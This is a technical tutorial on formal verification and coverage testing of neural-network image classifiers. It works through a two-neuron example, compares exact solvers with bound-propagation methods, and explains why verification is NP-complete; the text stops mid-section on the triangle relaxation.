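# Formal verification of image classifiers and coverage criteria for testing them

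## What it means for an image classifier to be robust, and for that to be proved

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, animals or traffic signs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which can give different labels to a picture and a barely altered copy of it. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no alteration within a stated set changes the label. Coverage criteria, which come from software testing, measure how thoroughly a collection of test images has exercised the network, on the assumption that more thorough testing reveals more failures. Both need an exact definition of failure.

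### The classifier as a function

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A network for MNIST is a function that maps those 784 numbers to ten scores, one per digit, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest score as the label.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, gives the standard form of this function. A linear layer computes Wz + b, where z is the input vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. An activation function is then applied to each number in the result separately. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Each unit that computes one of these numbers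 is called a neuron. The network alternates these two operations, and the last linear layer gives the scores. Training sets W and b, and verification starts from the trained network.

This description also covers networks that use convolution, average pooling or batch normalisation. The first two are common in image networks, and all three are linear operations (batch normalisation only once training is over), as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, with a separate formula for each piece. Without them, the whole network would be a single linear function, and proofs about it would be easy.

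### Adversarial examples

The demand for proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for tiny changes to correctly classified images that would switch the label. They found such changes for every network and every sample they studied, from small MNIST networks to AlexNet, the photograph classifier that had won the ImageNet competition the year before. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An image made to fool one network often fooled another that was trained separately. Random noise rarely switched the label, which suggests that misclassified images are rare among an image's neighbours, even though a directed search finds them.

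*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. This is plausible because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear score. For example, suppose a score has 784 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. Each pixel adds only 0.01, but together they add 7.84. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.28. The paper uses the same idea in a fast method for generating adversarial examples.

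Most of the defences that followed were later broken. Tjeng and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner broke several in 2017 by tailoring the attack to each defence, and that Athalye and colleagues broke more in 2018 that had only obscured the gradients attacks follow. A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

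Testing every neighbouring image is also infeasible. Suppose each MNIST pixel has 256 possible levels and may move by up to 25 of them. A fully black pixel can only get lighter, so it has 26 possible values, and no pixel has fewer. An image with 784 pixels therefore has at least 26 to the power 784 neighbours, a number with more than a thousand digits.

### Perturbation set, margin and local robustness

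A proof needs a precise meaning for "barely altered". The **perturbation set** of an input is the set of altered versions for which a property must hold. The most common choice is the **ℓ∞ ball of radius ε**, which contains all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full scale, independently of the others. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square. The ℓ2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance, is then a disc, and the ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the changes, is a diamond. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), one practical reason ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are popular is that linear constraints can describe both. Tjeng and colleagues also restrict the ball to legal images, whose pixel values lie between 0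 and 1.

Choosing the radius ε takes some judgement. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a negligible ε shows little about a network's real robustness, while a large one admits images that differ enough from the original that they should have a different label. At ε = 0.5, for example, every pixel can reach the value 0.5, so the perturbation set of every image contains the same uniform grey square. No classifier can label that square both "3" and "8", so none can be robust at this radius around both a 3 and an 8.

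The definition allows perturbations other than pixel-by-pixel changes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates robustness against deliberate attack from robustness against unintended corruption such as blur, snow or a shift in brightness. Perturbations can also be semantic, meaning changes with a physical meaning such as rotation, and these need quite different perturbation sets from the ℓ∞ ball.

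Next comes a measure of how safely the network gets an image right. Let y be the correct class and let s(j, x′) be the score of class j on a changed image x′. The **margin** is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x′) = s(y, x′) − max s(j, x′) over all classes j ≠ y

The label is right when the margin is positive. A network has **local robustness** at an image x if every input in the perturbation set around x gets the same, correct label:

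for all x′ in the perturbation set of x, margin(x′) > 0

A **counterexample** is an input in the perturbation set that the network misclassifies, meaning that the input's margin is zero or negative (a tie counts as a failure here). Li and colleagues treat robustness as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin in the set. The network is robust at x if that margin is positive; otherwise, the image that attains it is a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues show how to compute such a quantity by adding a few layers to the network, so that a verifier only has to decide whether one output number stays positive.

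Local robustness is a property of one image and its surroundings, so proving it for one photograph of a stop sign does not prove it for another. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be robust around every possible input, because an input close enough to the border between two classes always has neighbours on the other side.

Definitions also differ in which label the neighbours must receive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require the neighbours to share whatever label the network gives the central image. Under that definition, a network that reads a 7 and all its neighbours as a 1 is robust at that image. If the definition requires the correct label instead, the unaltered 7 is already a counterexample.

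### Sound and complete

A **verifier** is a program that checks whether a network has a stated property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is **sound** if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is **complete** if, given enough time, it returns "holds" whenever the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "holds" is complete. Szász and colleagues give the more realistic example of a search for adversarial examples that returns "holds" whenever it finds none. This search is complete, because it will find no counterexample if none exists, but it is not sound, because it may miss one that does. Soundness makes the answer "holds" a proof, and completeness determines how often a user gets that answer when the property does hold.

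The phrase "given enough time" also matters. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of the cases. In most of their experiments, they limited the solver to 1,200 seconds per image.

Readers who go on to the literature should check how each author uses the two words:

- Liu and colleagues ask more of a complete verifier. It must never answer "unknown", and it may answer "violated" only when the property really fails.
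- *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) moves false alarms to the other heading: a sound algorithm there produces only valid proofs and only genuine counterexamples.
- Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" for methods that can only show some false properties to be false, which is to say attacks. Their "complete" methods settle every property correctly, so the word includes what others call soundness.
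- Meng and colleagues observe that the two terms trade places altogether if the aim is to find violations instead of proving that there are none.

The disagreement is only about words, but a reader who misses it can take "complete" for a promise that the author never made.

### Limits on robust accuracy from above and below

Local robustness concerns one image, so researchers summarise a network by its robust accuracy, the share of test images at which it is locally robust. Usually nobody knows this number exactly, but an attack gives an upper bound on it and a sound verifier gives a lower bound.

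Suppose we test a classifier on 100 images at a fixed ε. A verifier proves local robustness for 60 of them. An attack finds counterexamples for 25, including any images that the network misclassifies unaltered. The verifier returns "unknown" for the remaining 15, and the attack finds no counterexamples for them. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 60%, if none of those 15 are robust, and 75%, if all of them are.

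The 60% is the **certified accuracy**, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier has proved locally robust. Running only the attack would give 75%, which many papers call empirical robust accuracy. The certified figure may understate the true robust accuracy and the empirical figure may overstate it, because any number of the 15 undecided images in the invented test might be robust. As *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains, the empirical figure refers to a fixed set of attacks, so a better attack may lower it. No attack within the perturbation set can lower the certified figure, but a better verifier may raise it. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean a fragile network or just a weak verifier.

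Comparing the two figures can also reveal errors, because empirical accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy if the certificates are correct. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) ran AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, against a network with certificates and found that empirical accuracy was higher than certified accuracy at every perturbation size. If an attack ever finds a counterexample for an image that a verifier has marked "holds", the verifier contains an error, even if its design is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes this as the way to expose such errors. An attack that finds no counterexample does not show that the verifier is right.

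The two limits are sometimes equal. Tjeng and colleagues ran a complete verifier on an MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1 and found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others, so the robust accuracy on that test set was exactly 95.62%.

Even an exact figure describes only the images in the test set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* proves, under a mild assumption about the data, that certified accuracy over the whole population of images is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the ball. However, researchers can measure certified accuracy only on a sample. For 60 successes among 100 randomly drawn images, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

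### Coverage in ordinary software

Programmers faced the question of how much testing is enough long before neural networks became common. A tester runs a program on a set of inputs, called the test suite, and compares each output with the correct one. A **coverage criterion** lists what the suite must exercise, and the coverage score is the share of that list the suite exercised. The simplest criterion lists every statement in the code, so full statement coverage means that each statement ran at least once.

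Testers measure code coverage because tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that goes wrong only when its input equals one particular number. If the input can be any 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting it. A coverage report immediately shows that a branch has never run, so the tester can inspect it.

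Stricter criteria also cover the individual conditions within a program's decisions. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which guidance for avionics software uses for the most critical applications. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", two tests are enough to make each of the three conditions, and the whole decision, true once and false once. MC/DC also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself, and four tests are enough for this. In one pair of them, only "a > 3" changes, and the decision changes with it. Sun, Huang and colleagues concede that even for ordinary programs, it is arguable how far high coverage ensures correct behaviour.

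This is hard to carry over to a neural network. A network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and every image passes through the same lines. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, not in "if" and "else" statements written by a programmer. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The same paper introduces the share of neurons activated as a separate criterion, called neuron coverage.

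The closest thing in the network to a program's branch is a ReLU, which is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. An input's **activation pattern** records which ReLUs are on and which are off. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) compare activation patterns to the execution paths of a program. The comparison has some merit because fixing the pattern determines whether each ReLU copies its input or outputs zero, which reduces the network to one linear formula.

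But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 to the power 300 patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, and the same paper calls a test suite that covers all of them intractable for networks of practical size. Any usable criterion has to select a much smaller set of things to test, and it is far from obvious which ones. A tester can ask what a program ought to do at a branch because a programmer wrote the branch for a reason, but an activation pattern is a by-product of training, and usually nobody can say what the network ought to do under it. One passing test also does not show that the network is correct for every image with that pattern, because a linear formula can be positive for one image and negative for another with the same ReLUs on.

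### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. One can think of them as an image of two pixels, on a scale where −1 is black, 0 is mid-grey and 1 is white. The reference input is (0, 0), and the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around it, which is the whole square of possible inputs. There are two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and the margin is

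m = k − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

where k is a constant. To read this as a classifier with two classes, let m be the score of the correct class and let the other class always score 0. At the reference input both neurons output zero, so m = k, and the label is right for any positive k. The two neurons are the same as in the first layer of a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, and Bunel and colleagues explain their own method on a very similar toy.

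The network is locally robust at (0, 0) when k = 2.5 but not when k = 1.9. In both cases, a verifier has to determine whether m is positive for all x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. A sound and complete verifier should, given enough time, return "holds" for k = 2.5. For k = 1.9, a sound verifier cannot return "holds", and the most useful result is "violated" with a pair of pixel values at which the label is wrong.

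## Exact verification by constraint solving, and why it is hard

A short calculation settles both cases of the two-neuron network. Fixing the activation pattern makes the margin a linear formula. The inputs with that pattern satisfy linear constraints, because each ReLU is on where some linear expression is positive and off where it is negative. Minimising a linear formula under linear constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

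The two diagonals of the square of possible inputs separate the four patterns:

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Part of the square | Margin | Smallest margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle | k − 2·x1 | k − 2, along the right edge |
| on | off | top triangle | k − x1 − x2 | k − 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom triangle | k − x1 + x2 | k − 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | left triangle | k | k |

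The smallest margin over the whole square is therefore k − 2. For k = 2.5 this is 0.5, so the property holds. For k = 1.9 it is −0.1, and (1, 0) is a counterexample.

The same procedure works for deeper networks. Once the pattern of the first layer is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are linear in the pixels, and so on up to the scores. However, each **unstable neuron**, whose input can have either sign within the perturbation set, may double the number of patterns. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the set has only one state. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2 to the power n linear programs to solve. At a million programs per second, solving them for 60 unstable neurons could take more than 36,000 years.

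Some patterns may never occur. If 300 ReLUs in one layer all take the same two pixels as input, their 300 boundary lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than 2^300. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists only the regions that exist. It cuts the input space along the boundaries of the first layer, cuts each piece along the boundaries of the second, and so on through the layers, then solves one linear program per piece. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the running time grows roughly as n^(h·d). The algorithm is useful for two inputs but far too slow for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

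### Reluplex: splitting only when necessary

Practical exact verifiers try to settle many patterns at once. The best-known early example is Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in 2017. It is a satisfiability solver for arithmetic constraints, so it looks for a counterexample, meaning values for the pixels and neurons that obey every equation of the network and make the margin zero or negative. The property is violated if Reluplex finds such values and holds if it proves that there are none.

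An ordinary solver of this kind would split the problem in two for each ReLU, with one case for "on" and one for "off". Reluplex delays these splits by extending the simplex method for linear programs, which starts from values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one by one. Reluplex also temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, and repairs the mismatch later. It splits on a ReLU only if it has had to repair that ReLU too many times.

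For the two-neuron network with k = 1.9, a search could go roughly as follows:

1. Start with every variable at zero. The margin is 1.9, but a counterexample needs a margin of at most 0.
2. Raise the output of the first ReLU to 1.9. The margin is now 0, but the input of that ReLU is still 0.
3. Raise its input to 1.9 by setting both pixels to 0.95. The second ReLU has input 0 and output 0, so every constraint is satisfied.

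The solver has found a counterexample without splitting at all.

For k = 2.5, repairs alone cannot succeed, because no counterexample exists. Suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU. If it is off, the second would have to output at least 2.5, but its input never exceeds 2. This contradiction rules out two activation patterns. If the first ReLU is on, the solver splits on the second. If the second is off, x1 + x2 would have to reach 2.5, and if it is on, 2·x1 would have to reach 2.5. Neither is possible. The proof needs three cases instead of four. In a large network, a contradiction after a few splits can rule out a huge number of patterns, but in the worst case the solver still has to split on every unstable neuron.

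### Mixed-integer programming: a switch for every ReLU

The other standard encoding gives the whole problem to an optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let s be the input of a ReLU and z its output, and suppose we know that s lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. In the form that Tjeng and colleagues use, a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on, and four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

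- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u·δ
- z ≤ s − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force z = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect. Both ReLUs in the two-neuron network have l = −2 and u = 2, so the complete program has two pixels, two outputs and two switches.

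The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program whose minimum is never higher than the true smallest margin. If that minimum is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the solver picks one δ, fixes it at 0 in one case and at 1 in the other, and examines both cases in the same way.

The bounds l and u must be valid, or the program may exclude a real counterexample. Valid but loose bounds leave the answer correct but make the first linear program less informative, so the solver has to split more often. Tight bounds can also show that a neuron is stable, in which case it needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and do more work on a neuron only if its state remains uncertain.

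An optimiser can also find the distance to the nearest counterexample. For k = 1.9, the smallest margin in a ball of radius r is 1.9 − 2r, so the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.95. This distance gives a user more information than a result of "violated" at a radius chosen in advance.

### Huang and colleagues: searching a grid of image changes

Neither encoding is specific to images. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017) starts from image classifiers and from changes, such as scratches or different lighting, that should not alter the label a person would give. Its method defines a region around an image, or around the activations the image produces in some layer, and a set of small fixed steps by which selected values can move up or down. These steps produce a finite grid of changed versions within the region, which the method searches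 exhaustively using a constraint solver. It continues the search layer by layer, refining the steps as it goes.

This approach could handle photograph classifiers much larger than the networks exact solvers could handle at the time, but its guarantee is limited. It covers only the chosen region and family of changes, and for large networks the search varied only a small selection of values. The guarantee also assumes that the steps are fine enough that no change of label is missed between neighbouring grid points.

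The last assumption can fail even in the two-neuron network. With k = 1.9, a search that moves each pixel from −0.9 to 0.9 in steps of 0.3 checks 49 points. The smallest margin among them is 0.1, so the search finds no counterexamples, although some exist nearer the edge of the square.

Checking a grid of points can prove the property if there is a limit on how fast the margin can change. Here the margin changes by at most twice the largest pixel change. Every point in the square is within 0.15 of a grid point, so its margin is at most 0.3 lower than the margin at that grid point. For k = 2.5, the smallest margin on the grid is 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.4 everywhere, which proves the property. For k = 1.9, the same reasoning guarantees only a margin of at least −0.2, which does not prove the property.

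### What the first exact tools could handle

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools handled networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The organisers of the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

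Listing every region would not have worked, even with only five inputs. Fifty boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers of 50 ReLUs might produce about 10³⁸ regions. The solver had to reach an answer by checking only a tiny fraction of them.

Tjeng and colleagues soon reported results for image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, several hundred times as many as in earlier work. The total number of ReLUs is a poor measure of difficulty, however. Because the perturbation sets were small and the networks had been trained to be robust, most neurons were stable and needed no switch.

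### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

Better engineering can reduce the number of cases, but there is good reason to think that no verifier can be both complete and fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by showing that a logic problem known to be hard can be expressed as a question about a ReLU network.

The problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause, such as "p or not q or r", has three variables or negated variables. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v ReLUs. The benchmark is meant to expose bugs in verifiers, since its designer knows the right answer in advance.

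One can build such a network as follows. Each pixel x stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and a negated variable is 1 − x. The clause "p or not q or r" gets the neuron

ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

This neuron outputs 1 if p and r are false and q is true, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for every other assignment. The sum of these neurons' outputs is the number of false clauses.

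A pixel can also take values such as 0.5, which mean neither true nor false. Two more ReLUs per pixel supply a penalty for this:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The penalty is zero at 0 and at 1, and rises to 0.5 halfway between. In general it equals the distance from x to the nearer of the two ends. The benchmark has separate outputs for the clauses and the penalties, but we can add them up and subtract a half to get a single margin:

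margin = (sum of the clause neurons) + (sum of the penalties) − 1/2

If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment violates no clause and incurs no penalty, so the margin there is −1/2 and the assignment is a counterexample.

If the formula cannot be satisfied, the margin is at least 1/2 everywhere. Rounding every pixel of any image to 0 or 1 gives an image that must break some clause. If the rounding moved the three pixels in that clause by a total of t, then before rounding the clause neuron was at least 1 − t and the penalties for those pixels added up to exactly t. Together they contribute at least 1, and no other term in the two sums is negative.

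The possible inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around a uniform grey image, so the network is locally robust at that image exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, since 3-SAT can express them all. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is itself such a problem, because checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. These two facts together make it NP-complete. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no algorithm whose running time is always bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

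### What NP-completeness does and does not rule out

Verification remains hard for other perturbation sets. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output over any set that contains a small open region, which includes all the usual kinds of balls. Verification can also be hard without many pixels. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a version of the problem is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. These networks have to be deep, so their complexity comes from many layers, whereas in the 3-SAT construction it came from many pixels.

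Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. A fast method may still compute sound bounds on the output, but it cannot guarantee that they are always reasonably close to the true values.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, any fast verifier will fail on some networks, but the proof uses networks constructed to encode logic problems rather than networks trained on images. This is compatible with the exact result that Tjeng and colleagues obtained for an MNIST classifier.

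*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases are not isolated points that disappear when random noise is added to every weight and bias. The proof relies on a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every starting network, even after the noise is added. The theorem does not establish how hard a typical trained classifier is to verify, because the starting network can still be one built to encode a puzzle. Whether exact verification is practical for a typical trained classifier remains a question for experiments.

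### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial running times, but not those between polynomial and exponential. For stronger lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2 to the power c·n for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

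Verification is NP-complete whether or not this hypothesis holds. The 3-SAT construction is unchanged, and the new running times are still far above any polynomial. Nor do the new algorithms make verifiers faster. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithms bring nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can require too many extra variables. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

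Some finer results about verification did assume the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues used it to argue that listing regions is essentially the best possible method: for a fixed number of layers, the number of inputs d has to appear in the exponent of the running time, roughly in proportion. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) used it to rule out certain faster-than-exponential algorithms for approximating how small a change can fool a network. Both arguments have lost their premise. That does not make their conclusions false, and other assumptions can probably replace most of what was lost:

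- Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker result without the hypothesis. Under the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can confine the effect of d to a separate factor and leave a fixed polynomial in the size of the network.
- Their stronger bound starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that a new hypothesis of Szeider's restores the old lower bound for that problem, so the bound for verification should return with it.
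- Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many lower bounds survive under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents. They do not discuss neural networks, but their theorem applies to the 3-SAT network above, which has only one ReLU per clause and two per variable. It rules out verifying every network with n ReLUs in time 2 to the power n^0.99, even if we allow an extra polynomial factor.

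Under that older hypothesis, then, the worst case remains very nearly as bad as trying every activation pattern.

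## Proving robustness by bounding the network's outputs

A positive lower bound on the margin is enough to prove robustness, so a verifier does not need to compute the exact minimum.

Verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin by **relaxation**. They replace the set of behaviours that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains all of them, and minimise the margin over that set, so the result cannot be higher than the true minimum.

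A negative bound does not show whether the network is robust, because the low margin may come from a combination of neuron values that no image produces. For the two-neuron network, a relaxation that underestimates the minimum margin by 1 gives a bound of −0.5 for k = 2.5, where the network is robust, and −1.1 for k = 1.9, where it is not. With only such a bound, a verifier must return "unknown" unless it tightens the relaxation or splits the problem into cases.

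The methods below are all sound and incomplete. They differ mainly in how much information they keep about how neurons depend on each other, and in how much computation that takes.

### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation keeps a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. A pixel's bounds are its brightness plus or minus ε. To find the lower bound of a linear layer's output, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower bound and each negative weight by its input's upper bound, then adds the products and the bias. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) gives the rule in matrix form. If the inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the verifier applies the ReLU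 to both bounds.

In the two-neuron network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2. With k = 2.5, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so this bound is too low by 2.

The loss occurs because the calculation lets both neurons output 2 at the same time, even though the first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = −1. After the first layer, the intervals don't reflect that both neurons take the same two pixels as input. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and loose intervals in one layer make the next layer's intervals even looser.

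Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, once with the weights W and once with their absolute values |W|. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes this method as the least computationally demanding incomplete verifier. The bounds are usually too loose to certify networks trained in the ordinary way, but researchers also use them during training to make networks easier to certify.

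### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents every neuron's value as a linear formula in the same unknowns, each between −1 and 1, which preserves how the neurons jointly depend on the pixels. In the two-neuron network, let the pixels be x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The ReLU inputs are then e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Their sum is 2·e1, so it cannot exceed 2, whereas intervals would allow 4. Linear layers turn these formulas into other linear formulas, so they introduce no loss of precision.

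A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier encloses its graph between two parallel lines. If the input s of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, both lines have slope u/(u − l). The lower one passes through the origin, and the upper one joins the two ends of the graph. A new unknown records the position between the lines. For l = −2 and u = 2, this gives

ReLU(s) = s/2 + 1/2 + e/2, with e between −1 and 1

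The two ReLU outputs therefore add up to e1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2, where e3 and e4 are the new unknowns. This is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5.

Some zonotope bounds can be looser than the interval bounds. The lower line allows the ReLU to output −1 at s = −2, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The zonotope therefore puts the largest possible margin at 3.5, while intervals give the correct value of 2.5.

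The main drawback of zonotopes is memory use. Each neuron needs one coefficient for every pixel, plus one for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. A layer of 1,000 neurons in an MNIST network needs at least 784,000 coefficients, compared with 2,000 numbers for intervals. Current tools still use zonotopes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier CORA sends zonotopes through the network in batches on a graphics processor (GPU), and PyRAT works with several kinds of zonotope.

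### Linear bounds carried backwards

CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, does not require the two lines to be parallel. DeepPoly, published a year later, is mathematically identical, as Baader and colleagues note. For an unstable ReLU, both methods use

α·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l)

where the slope α can be any number between 0 and 1. The usual rule is to choose α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and α = 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the two lines. CROWN also has linear bounds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

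The verifier starts from the margin and works back towards the pixels:

1. Write the margin as a linear formula in the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, this is the lower line if the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
3. Write the ReLU inputs as linear formulas in the outputs of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
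4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.
5. Find the lowest value of the resulting formula in the perturbation set.

The last step is a direct calculation, with no search. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x0, the lowest value of a·x + c is a·x0 + c − ε·(|a1| + |a2| + ...). The formulas for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls are equally simple.

In the two-neuron network, both ReLU outputs have the coefficient −1, so the verifier uses the upper line s/2 + 1 for each:

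m ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 − 1 − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − x1

The x2 terms cancel, and the lowest value is −0.5. If the verifier instead converted its formulas into numbers after every layer, the terms would not cancel and the method would reduce to interval bound propagation.

The lines depend on the bounds l and u, so the verifier must compute l and u for every neuron before it can bound the margin. It does this by running the same procedure with each neuron in place of the margin. Bounding a neuron in the tenth layer requires a pass back through the nine layers before it, so the total time grows with the square of the number of layers.

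Graphics processors suit this method because nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, the operation they perform fastest. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares the procedure to backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients when training a network, and reports that one pass takes about as long as a gradient pass. The verifier can bound all the neurons in a layer at once, and can process many images, or many pieces of one perturbation set, in a single batch.

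Memory can limit the computation of these bounds. Bounding 1,000 neurons at once while passing through a layer of 10,000 requires storing ten million coefficients, and the processor also has to hold the network's weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) divides the weights among several GPUs, using methods developed for training large models.

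### The triangle relaxation

CROWN's single lower line forces a choice. Both ReLU(s) ≥ 0 and ReLU(s) ≥ s are true, but one line cannot express both. The triangle relaxation keeps both and adds the upper line. If z is the output of the ReLU, the constraints are

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l)

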